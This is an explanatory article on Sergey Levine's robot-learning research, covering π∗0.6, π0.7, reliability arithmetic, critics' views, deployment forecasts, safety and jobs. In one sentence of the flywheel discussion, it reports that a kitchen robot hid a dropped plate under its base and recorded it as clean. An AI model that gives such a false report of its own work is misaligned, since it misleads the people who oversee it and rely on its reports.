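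The scores are uncertain because each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials. With 20 trials per model, the dresser result would be 5 successes against 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Levine also used the project to argue against starting with YouTube videos and adding robot data later, but the researchers never tried that order. Their videos showed people repeating a chosen task with their hands tracked, which made the videos much easier to learn from than YouTube's.

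### Learning from the robot's own attempts

To go beyond imitation, Levine's company built π∗0.6 ("pi star 0.6"), a model it described in November 2025. Its training method, Recap, combines reinforcement learning with human corrections:

1. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from demonstrations and let the robot attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over the controls to correct a mistake.
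2. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain before the robot succeeds, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Engineers use these estimates to find out whether each action did better or worse than expected. Suppose 200 steps remain. If the robot acts for 50 steps and the new estimate is 120, it has gained 200 − (50 + 120) = 30 steps. If it spills the coffee grounds and the estimate rises to 400, it has lost 250.
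4. They label each action as good or bad by this measure, and count human corrections as good. The model then trains on all the actions, with the label as part of its input.
5. When the robot goes to work, they set the label to "good". They can then collect new attempts and repeat the process.

Recap only scores actions that the robot or a person took, so it avoids offline RL's problem of overestimating the value of untried actions. The company reported that Recap more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

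Levine usually illustrates the project with two long runs. One robot folded boxes for several days at Dandelion Chocolate, a factory across the street from the company's office. Another made espresso at the office for 13 hours. It "screwed up a few times", he told The Peterman Pod, and when it spilled coffee grounds, it fetched a cloth and wiped them up. When the host asked whether it did this by itself, Levine explained that a person had updated the robot's instructions about every five minutes, or roughly 150 times over the run, and had told it when to clean the machine. The run is evidence that the robot can keep working for hours and clean when told to, but it doesn't show that the robot could manage a coffee station on its own. Levine's account doesn't include how many drinks the robot attempted or served, so readers can't calculate its success rate.

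### The generalist against its own specialists

For π∗0.6, the company had trained a separate specialist for each task. In April 2026 it introduced a single model, π0.7, that did the same tasks without separate training for each. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. The model was competitive at all three, and completed more boxes and more of the harder laundry per hour than the specialists did.

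π0.7 learned from the specialists it matched, so although the result resembles what Levine predicts, it isn't evidence that broad data makes specialist training unnecessary. The training data included the specialists' recorded attempts, and when Ai and colleagues left out all recordings of earlier models at work, π0.7 did significantly worse on every task. Someone therefore had to train good specialists before the generalist could match them. This may still be a useful way to build robots, since one model can collect the skills of many.

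The researchers also had to stop the model from averaging good and bad recordings. They labeled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask the model for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, models trained without these labels could get worse as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while models trained with the labels kept improving.

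π0.7 also performed some tasks from a challenge set by Benjie Holson, a former colleague of Levine's at Google's parent company, Alphabet. In autumn 2025 Holson published a list of household jobs that he thought would be hard for robots, such as washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Levine told Automated that his company could solve "almost all" of them with its existing model and a little specialized data, and that the people collecting the data did all the work. Adapting a general model this cheaply is good evidence that broad training is useful. It is different from doing the jobs without any demonstrations, and Levine gave no success rates.

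The later π0.7 tests covered three of these jobs: making the sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out, and driving through a self-closing door. The general model came close to the specialists on each. But the scoring allowed partial credit, so a robot that made a sandwich but failed to cut it all the way through would keep most of its nine points.

### Folding a shirt with an unfamiliar arm

Levine's favorite example of skills moving between robots comes from the same model. The company had collected most of its folding data with a pair of light arms, and none with the UR5e, a heavier industrial arm that needs different movements. It did have data of the UR5e doing other things. The researchers asked π0.7 to fold a T-shirt with two UR5e arms, using generated pictures as an intermediate step:

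1. A high-level model or a person gives a short instruction for the next part of the task.
2. A separate image model takes the current camera views and produces pictures of how they should look when that part is done.
3. π0.7 receives the real and generated views and outputs 50 motor commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the model plans again.
4. The image model makes new pictures when the instruction changes, or after four seconds.

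Levine explained on The Peterman Pod why this helps. Working out joint angles for an unfamiliar arm is hard, but picturing that arm holding a shirt is fairly easy for a model that has seen the arm in many positions and shirts at every stage of folding. The model can then work out the angles from that picture. In the experiment, π0.7 could also fold shirts without the pictures, though less well, so they were not as essential as he made them sound.

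For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators steered the same arms remotely. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, but had never folded a shirt with this one. Each made three attempts with no warm-up, and every attempt started with the shirt flat on the table. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. The 80.6% must reflect an adjustment or a different count, since no whole number of successes out of 30 gives that figure. On a measure that gives partial credit, the operators scored 90.9% and the model 85.6%. The model did about as well as experts first trying an awkward machine, which is impressive for a robot but well below a person folding by hand.

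The model also changed its technique rather than just replaying the recorded movements. Operators of the light arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the shirt from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

### How far skills combine

Ai and colleagues directly tested the kind of air-fryer example Levine uses. They had collected no robot data for cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, although similar appliances appeared in human videos and in other labs' data. The robot failed when asked to do the whole job at once, but a person could talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these sessions to train a high-level model to give the instructions, and it did about as well as the person. π0.7 could do some shorter jobs without coaching, such as wiping a pair of headphones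 or spinning a desk fan.

The best support for Levine's view that variety produces this ability is an experiment in which researchers removed a fifth of the robot data. When they removed the fifth with the most varied tasks, performance on unfamiliar short jobs fell sharply. A model trained without a random fifth did significantly better. Both models had the same amount of data, so the difference came from the variety of the data.

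Success rates were usually between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. The researchers conceded that they couldn't be sure which tasks were really new, because a dataset this large may contain a related movement under another label. They argued that recombining old pieces is what compositional generalization means. That is reasonable, but recombining two skills is harder than repeating a movement from an overlooked recording, and the success rate alone doesn't show which the robot did.

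The same doubt applies to the unplanned behaviors Levine likes to describe. He told Patel that after the laundry robot threw its second shirt back into the bin, the team tried dropping other things on the table, and the robot removed them "every time". He didn't say how many times they tried. On The Peterman Pod he added that, with some detective work, one could trace the behavior to a piece of training data. Another robot picked up a shopping bag that had tipped over, and he assumed someone had once done this during data collection.

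He finds some of the mistakes more interesting. A robot running π0.5 was putting away utensils and couldn't open the drawer, so it moved along and started putting them in the oven. An oven is also a container, and Levine compared the choice to one a child might make. These stories can suggest experiments, but the people telling them remember the surprising moments and have no reason to count the dull ones. Levine's own rule that generalization has to be judged over many trials applies to these stories as much as to a competitor's video. He also warned Patel that viewers of a three-minute clip can mistake a basic early version for the finished goal.

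### Tests outside the company

The results for human video, π∗0.6 and π0.7 all come from Levine's company, which chose the tasks and scored the attempts. Outside researchers can test the earlier models whose weights it has released. In *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), a team at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0. The robot often moved sensibly in scenes it had never seen, without any extra training. It also sometimes froze mid-task, and its success depended on how the researchers worded the instruction. π0 is several versions older than π0.7, so these faults may have become rarer, but they are the kind a company would be least likely to show in demonstrations it selects itself.

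## His forecasts for useful robots, and his views on safety and work

### What he forecast

Levine's best-known forecast is that a robot able to run a household is five years away. He gave it at the end of a series of answers to different questions. Patel first asked him what year to expect his full vision, a robot that follows a standing instruction, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, for six months or a year. Levine didn't name a year. He said he thinks less about when the work will be finished than about "the date when the flywheel starts", when deployed robots' experience improves the model and so allows more deployment.

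| Date | What would happen | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A robot does a job that people actually want done | Single-digit years; he hoped for "one or two" |
| September 2025 | A robot runs a house as well as a housekeeper | Single-digit years with some luck; a median of five when pressed |
| August 2026 | The flywheel starts in structured work | Perhaps "now or next year" |
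| August 2026 | The flywheel starts in unstructured places, such as homes | Perhaps "a few more years out", probably less than a decade |

Levine's household forecasts from the two years describe different events. On The Peterman Pod in August 2026, he estimated when home robots would start learning on the job, which comes well before they can run the home. If they start in 2029, they will have about a year to become full housekeepers by 2030, his earlier median. He didn't withdraw that median, but the later answer makes it look optimistic.

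Patel also argued that a robot able to run a house by itself could do most blue-collar work, so Levine must expect that within five years too. Levine did not adopt this forecast. He answered, "There's a nuance here," and compared robots with coding assistants, which gradually took on larger tasks and helped expert programmers most. Asked whether robots would be doing even a thousandth of all physical work by then, he said he wasn't prepared to give a percentage.

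Levine can't base these dates on a growth curve because, as he told The Peterman Pod, robotics hasn't reached the stage at which a bigger model and more data bring predictable improvement. He compared this with the time of GPT-2, an early language model that could write a coherent story about unicorns but solved few real problems. Lee places robotics a little further along, dating its "GPT-3 moment" to Google's RT-2 in July 2023. But Lee's date marks when the potential became visible, which is a different question from Levine's, whether anyone can predict what ten times more data would achieve. When the host of Automated complained that everything in robotics is always five to ten years away, Levine replied that this is about as far ahead as anyone can reasonably see.

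### Why he expects deployed robots to improve

A working robot produces data all day, but much of it may be of little use to a general model. On The Peterman Pod, Levine imagined a car company whose robot arm makes a million welds a month. Training on those welds would at best produce a robot slightly better at welding. On Automated, he said that a model may have very little left to learn from some repetitive tasks after a few hours.

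Developers have to choose whether to deploy robots first in structured workplaces or in homes. A structured workplace has predictable tasks and trained staff, so a robot can start there sooner, but each day of work adds little variety to its experience. A home offers far more variety but demands far more skill and safety. Levine described the choice as taking off "earlier, but with a smaller slope, or later, but with a larger slope". Suppose a factory robot starts today and gains one unit of skill a year, while a home robot starts in three years and gains three units a year. The home robot would catch up four and a half years from today. If it gained only 1.5 units a year, it would catch up nine years from today.

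Patel asked why the company didn't simply hire a hundred times more operators to record demonstrations. Levine said that this would let a robot do more tasks, but that usefulness also depends on speed, robustness and sensible reactions to odd situations, and the company didn't yet know which data would improve those. He told Automated that developers should collect perhaps ten times more data, find out which new methods it makes possible, and then scale up again. For example, once his company's models had good enough motor skills, people could improve them without steering the arm, by writing down the step the robot should have chosen at a given moment, such as "pick up the towel" rather than "pick up the plate".

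Patel objected that language models are already in wide use without an obvious flywheel. Levine said they do have one, with people in the loop, because developers study what the models do and adjust them. He expects this to be slightly easier with robots because physical mistakes are easy to see. A badly folded shirt is obvious, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. But his own kitchen robot is a counterexample. It hid a dropped plate under its base and recorded it as clean, so it couldn't learn from the mistake unless someone noticed.

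Cheaper hardware also helps, because the same money buys more robots, which collect more data. Levine told Patel that the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, though that was a complete mobile robot, so its price isn't directly comparable with the price of an arm. The arms he bought for his Berkeley lab cost $30,000 each, and those at his company cost about $3,000. He attributes the lower prices to larger production runs, better engineering and AI, since a robot with visual feedback can correct for an imprecise arm.

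### Robots and self-driving cars

Levine told The Peterman Pod that he finds it inspiring that he can walk outside in San Francisco and take a driverless Waymo, a technology that critics used to say would always be in the future, like nuclear fusion. Patel saw the history of driverless cars as a warning, since Google had started its project in 2009. If general-purpose robots also take about fifteen years, counting from RT-2, they will arrive in the late 2030s.

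Levine expects robots to progress faster than self-driving cars did, partly because they are starting later. He told Patel that a team in 2009 could engineer a good demonstration but would "hit a brick wall" when its perception system had to generalize. Today's models perceive far more reliably and can make reasonable guesses about things they have never experienced, such as what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. On The Peterman Pod, he added that the software running on the robot is much simpler than a traditional self-driving system. That makes it easier to build but not necessarily to make reliable, because engineers can't correct one faulty rule in a neural network.

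His stronger argument is that mistakes in many household chores are less serious than mistakes in driving. A sensible parent wouldn't let a teenager learn to drive alone, but many would let a child wash dishes unsupervised. A robot that misfolds a shirt can fold it again, finishing the job and learning how to avoid the error. The argument is good for laundry but weaker for cooking on a gas stove or handing out medicine.

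Levine also draws a lesson from the self-driving research of the 1990s, when engineers hoped to avoid the hard problems by putting magnetic sensors along highways. On The Peterman Pod he said the idea failed because even if it worked 99% of the time, a pedestrian or a piece of trash could make it fail. Waymo made progress by tackling San Francisco's messy streets directly, and he expects robots to need the same approach once they go even slightly beyond the fully structured factory. This is hard to reconcile with his timetable, because if a moderately structured job requires nearly as much intelligence as work in a home, robots shouldn't be ready for it years earlier unless people stand by to handle the exceptions.

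### The last few percent

Asked on The Peterman Pod for the most likely reason robots might fail to become useful in less than ten years, Levine chose reliability. People can reword a request when a chatbot gets it wrong, so even the first ChatGPT was useful, but a robot that needs the same attention saves its owner little work. He wants to raise success rates "from 95 to actually 100%".

Those five points matter a great deal over a day. If a household robot does 20 tasks a day, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that it completes all 20 is p²⁰.

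| Success rate per task | Chance of a faultless day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Half a day |
| 95% | 36% | 1 day |
| 99% | 82% | 5 days |
| 99.9% | 98% | 50 days |

Proving high reliability also takes a long time. A robot that completes 20 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that it fails less than once in a thousand tasks.

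A failure often creates a new and harder task. Levine's example on Automated was a robot that makes a good peanut butter sandwich nine times out of ten and drops the tenth on the floor. It then has to clean up before starting again, and may need to find a mop. But a robot that can recover doesn't have to be perfect the first time. If it succeeds at 95% of tasks and fixes nine out of ten failures, its effective success rate is 99.5%, and the chance of a day without a lasting failure rises from 36% to 90%.

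Levine proposed two milestones on The Peterman Pod. The first is a robot that starts work in an unfamiliar setting and improves through its own experience until it is reliable enough to use, instead of leveling off at around 50%. The second is a robot that uses common sense to recover from situations it never practiced. He expects reinforcement learning to provide much of the final improvement, but says this is "not yet a solved problem".

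### The critics

Ken Goldberg, another Berkeley roboticist, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need roughly that long to read a large language model's training text, and no similar store of robot experience exists. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* reports a related comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that by the age of four a child has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models.

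Levine told Patel that robots may well need as much experience as language models did, but that the useful question is how much they need before they can start collecting it at work. By a rough calculation, a million robots working eight hours a day would record 100,000 years of experience, or about 876 million hours, in less than four months. Manufacturers shipped about 15,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October report in *MIT Technology Review*. At that rate, those robots would need 20 years, even if competing companies pooled all their data. These figures only indicate the scale, because an hour of folding isn't equivalent to an hour of reading.

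Some companies are trying to close the gap with videos of people. The robot maker Figure pays people to film their daily activities, and 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026) reports that they uploaded more than 16 million videos in four months. The platform was receiving about 4.9 years of footage a day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of footage would take 56 years. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they gather data as they work. That is also a data flywheel, but it can start before a general model exists.

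Other critics doubt that more data is the answer. *Media Monitor* says that in the *MIT Technology Review* report, Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics called that premise fundamentally flawed, and LeCun argued that the approaches behind language models don't work for robots. The π0.7 experiments count against the broadest version of this claim, since a model of that kind folded shirts with an arm for which it had no folding data. They don't show that the same approach will reach 99.9%. The magazine also reported that Physical Intelligence later found small amounts of relevant training data that may explain its air-fryer result.

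Rodney Brooks objects to the kind of data used to train robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human hands depend on a rich sense of touch, which videos don't record and engineers have little experience of capturing. ALOHA, a project led by Tony Zhao, is one counterexample, though Levine, who co-authored its paper, didn't offer it as a reply to Brooks. It used two hobbyist arms costing about $7,000 each, with cameras and simple grippers. Levine recalled on The Peterman Pod that the robot could replace the batteries in a remote control and put a shoe on a mannequin's foot. Vision can evidently replace touch in more tasks than many roboticists expected. Brooks may still be right about tasks where the hand hides the object or where force matters more than position.

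In a 2026 post on how long technologies take to spread, Brooks adds that supply chains, deployments and customer support don't "just happen" once a machine works. This affects Levine's forecast for most blue-collar work more than his forecast for a single capable robot housekeeper.

Levine's five-year median falls between other forecasts. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects a breakthrough in two or three years, or five to ten if progress is poor, according to 机器之心. Hurst told *MIT Technology Review* that robots are ten years away from doing useful work in homes, *Media Monitor* reports. Both men sell robots, so they too have commercial interests.

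### What robots were doing in late 2026

Demonstration videos can't settle these disputes. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, and that the public has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try. Paid work is better evidence because customers notice when the work goes wrong.

The clearest case for Levine's approach comes from his own company, Physical Intelligence. On October 13, 2026, it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* that outside developers could adapt its latest models and run them over the internet. One partner, Actor, uses an autonomous wheel loader to scoop material into a dump truck in Utah, in what the company calls a real commercial deployment. Nobody sits in the loader, but someone may supervise it remotely. Another partner, Almond, spent four days adapting a model so that its robot could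 smooth the edges of parts used in the robot's own assembly. Physical Intelligence published no success rates for either job.

The loader started work no more than 13 months after Levine told Patel he hoped to see a useful robot in one or two years. He defined a useful robot as one that does a job people want done, competently enough to do it for real, so his hope has probably come true. There is less evidence of the flywheel, because Levine's milestone requires a robot that gets better mainly through its own experience. Physical Intelligence describes a process in which developers record demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use its failures to decide what to record next, so people still do most of the work of improving it.

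Some partners also had trouble with network connections. Levine had anticipated this in 2025, when he told Patel that cheap robots would probably do some of their computing remotely and become "dumber" when the connection was poor. More reliable robots would carry their own computers and cost more.

Humanoids were doing simpler work. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of *MIT Technology Review*, Agility's deployed robots moved bins, and Elon Musk had said in January that some of Tesla's Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in its factories. Complete robots were still expensive, even though cheap arms were available. 1X's home robot, Neo, cost $20,000 and still needed a remote operator for most tasks. Agility sold shares to the public in November. Its disclosures showed shorter charging times and longer working periods, but in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*,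 Black (2026) considers the robots' relatively high cost an obstacle to wide use.

### Safety

In 2020, Levine told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the pressing danger was machines that work badly because their objectives are "not optimized well enough", especially in cars and aircraft. He expected the opposite problem, machines that pursue a goal too well, to arise at some point. The notes for his 2022 appearance on The Robot Brains Podcast also list the dangers of machines not being intelligent enough.

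On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levine said that AI "absolutely" poses existential threats, as any powerful technology does. He divided the threats into people with bad intentions, systems with fatal flaws, and systems that are too capable. People with bad intentions worried him most, because people have caused the harm throughout history. He said he would contribute by building the best technology he could and promoting its responsible use.

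By August 2026 he expected capable robots to add to the concern that AI already causes. He told The Peterman Pod that AI that can do everything people do in the physical world should cause "strictly more" concern than AI that only uses computers. He had no detailed plan and admitted that his answer wasn't very satisfying. His company's approach is to release systems, see what goes right and wrong, and adjust, because nobody can predict how society will respond to a fast-moving technology.

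There is a good case for learning from robots in real use when the risks are low. Laboratory tests won't reveal everything that can happen in a working kitchen, and a light arm folding boxes can do only limited damage while its developers learn. Levine also suggests choosing tasks, places and hardware that make accidents less severe.

But some harms can't be undone, and a small trial may never reveal them. Suppose a robot seriously injures someone once in every 100 million tasks. In a trial with 100 robots, each doing 20 tasks a day, such an injury would happen on average once every 137 years. With a million robots working at the same rate, it would happen on average every five days. Developers who relied on watching and adjusting would learn of the danger only after deploying the robots widely.

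Where a robot works also matters more than Levine's examples of plates and shirts suggest. The first job in his company's announcement involves a wheel loader, which can kill someone, so a mistake there is close to the driving mistakes he contrasts with housework. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a robot for a bath, "nice and toasty". If the robot makes the water too hot, learning from the mistake won't undo the resident's burns. Gradual release also does little to stop people with bad intentions, Levine's main worry in 2020, because they will look for dangerous uses that ordinary customers never try. For such cases, developers need to limit force, speed and permitted tasks before release and monitor the robots afterward.

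### Jobs, education and the hardware supply chain

Levine dislikes picturing robots as mechanical people. He told Patel that cars or bulldozers are a better comparison, and that robots might be tiny or 100 feet tall. Asked on The Peterman Pod whether success would end human labor, he compared robots with computers. He said early computer scientists might have imagined room-sized machines running a country's policy, but people ended up with small computers in their pockets and refrigerators. He expects physical AI to spread similarly and help with many everyday tasks.

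He also expects robots to make workers more productive, as coding agents have done for the software engineers he knows, though he says the outcome "remains to be seen". In 2025 he told Patel that a robot and a person together would do much better than either alone. This is plausible for early robots, which need people to correct them. But he also argues, when discussing reliability, that a robot delivers its full value only when it works without that help. If he is right about both, robots may first work alongside people and later replace some of them.

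Levine's main recommendation for society is education, which he considers the best protection against the harmful effects of change. Patel objected that, by Moravec's paradox, the skills people spend years studying may be the easiest to automate. Levine answered that a good education gives people the flexibility to learn new skills, which matters more than any particular facts. Education helps a student more than a 50-year-old warehouse worker, who may need income or retraining long before better schools could make a difference.

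Chinese companies made nearly 90% of the humanoid robots shipped in 2025, according to *Media Monitor*. Patel asked why China wouldn't win by default if American companies supplied the algorithms and Chinese factories built the robots. Levine said the United States needs to invest in hardware as well as AI, and that his company builds many of its own parts. He added that robots, unlike phones, can help make more of themselves. Patel replied that this effect would be strongest where the supply chain already exists, which is a serious problem for Levine's argument.

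A year later Levine told The Peterman Pod that much of the hardware in robotics research comes from China and is good and relatively inexpensive. He would like to be able to buy it all domestically, but doesn't claim to know which industrial policies would rebuild an American supply chain. He also wants more companies to share data and work on learned models, and would welcome OpenAI or Anthropic entering the field. Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* that Google DeepMind is already putting its Gemini models into humanoids.
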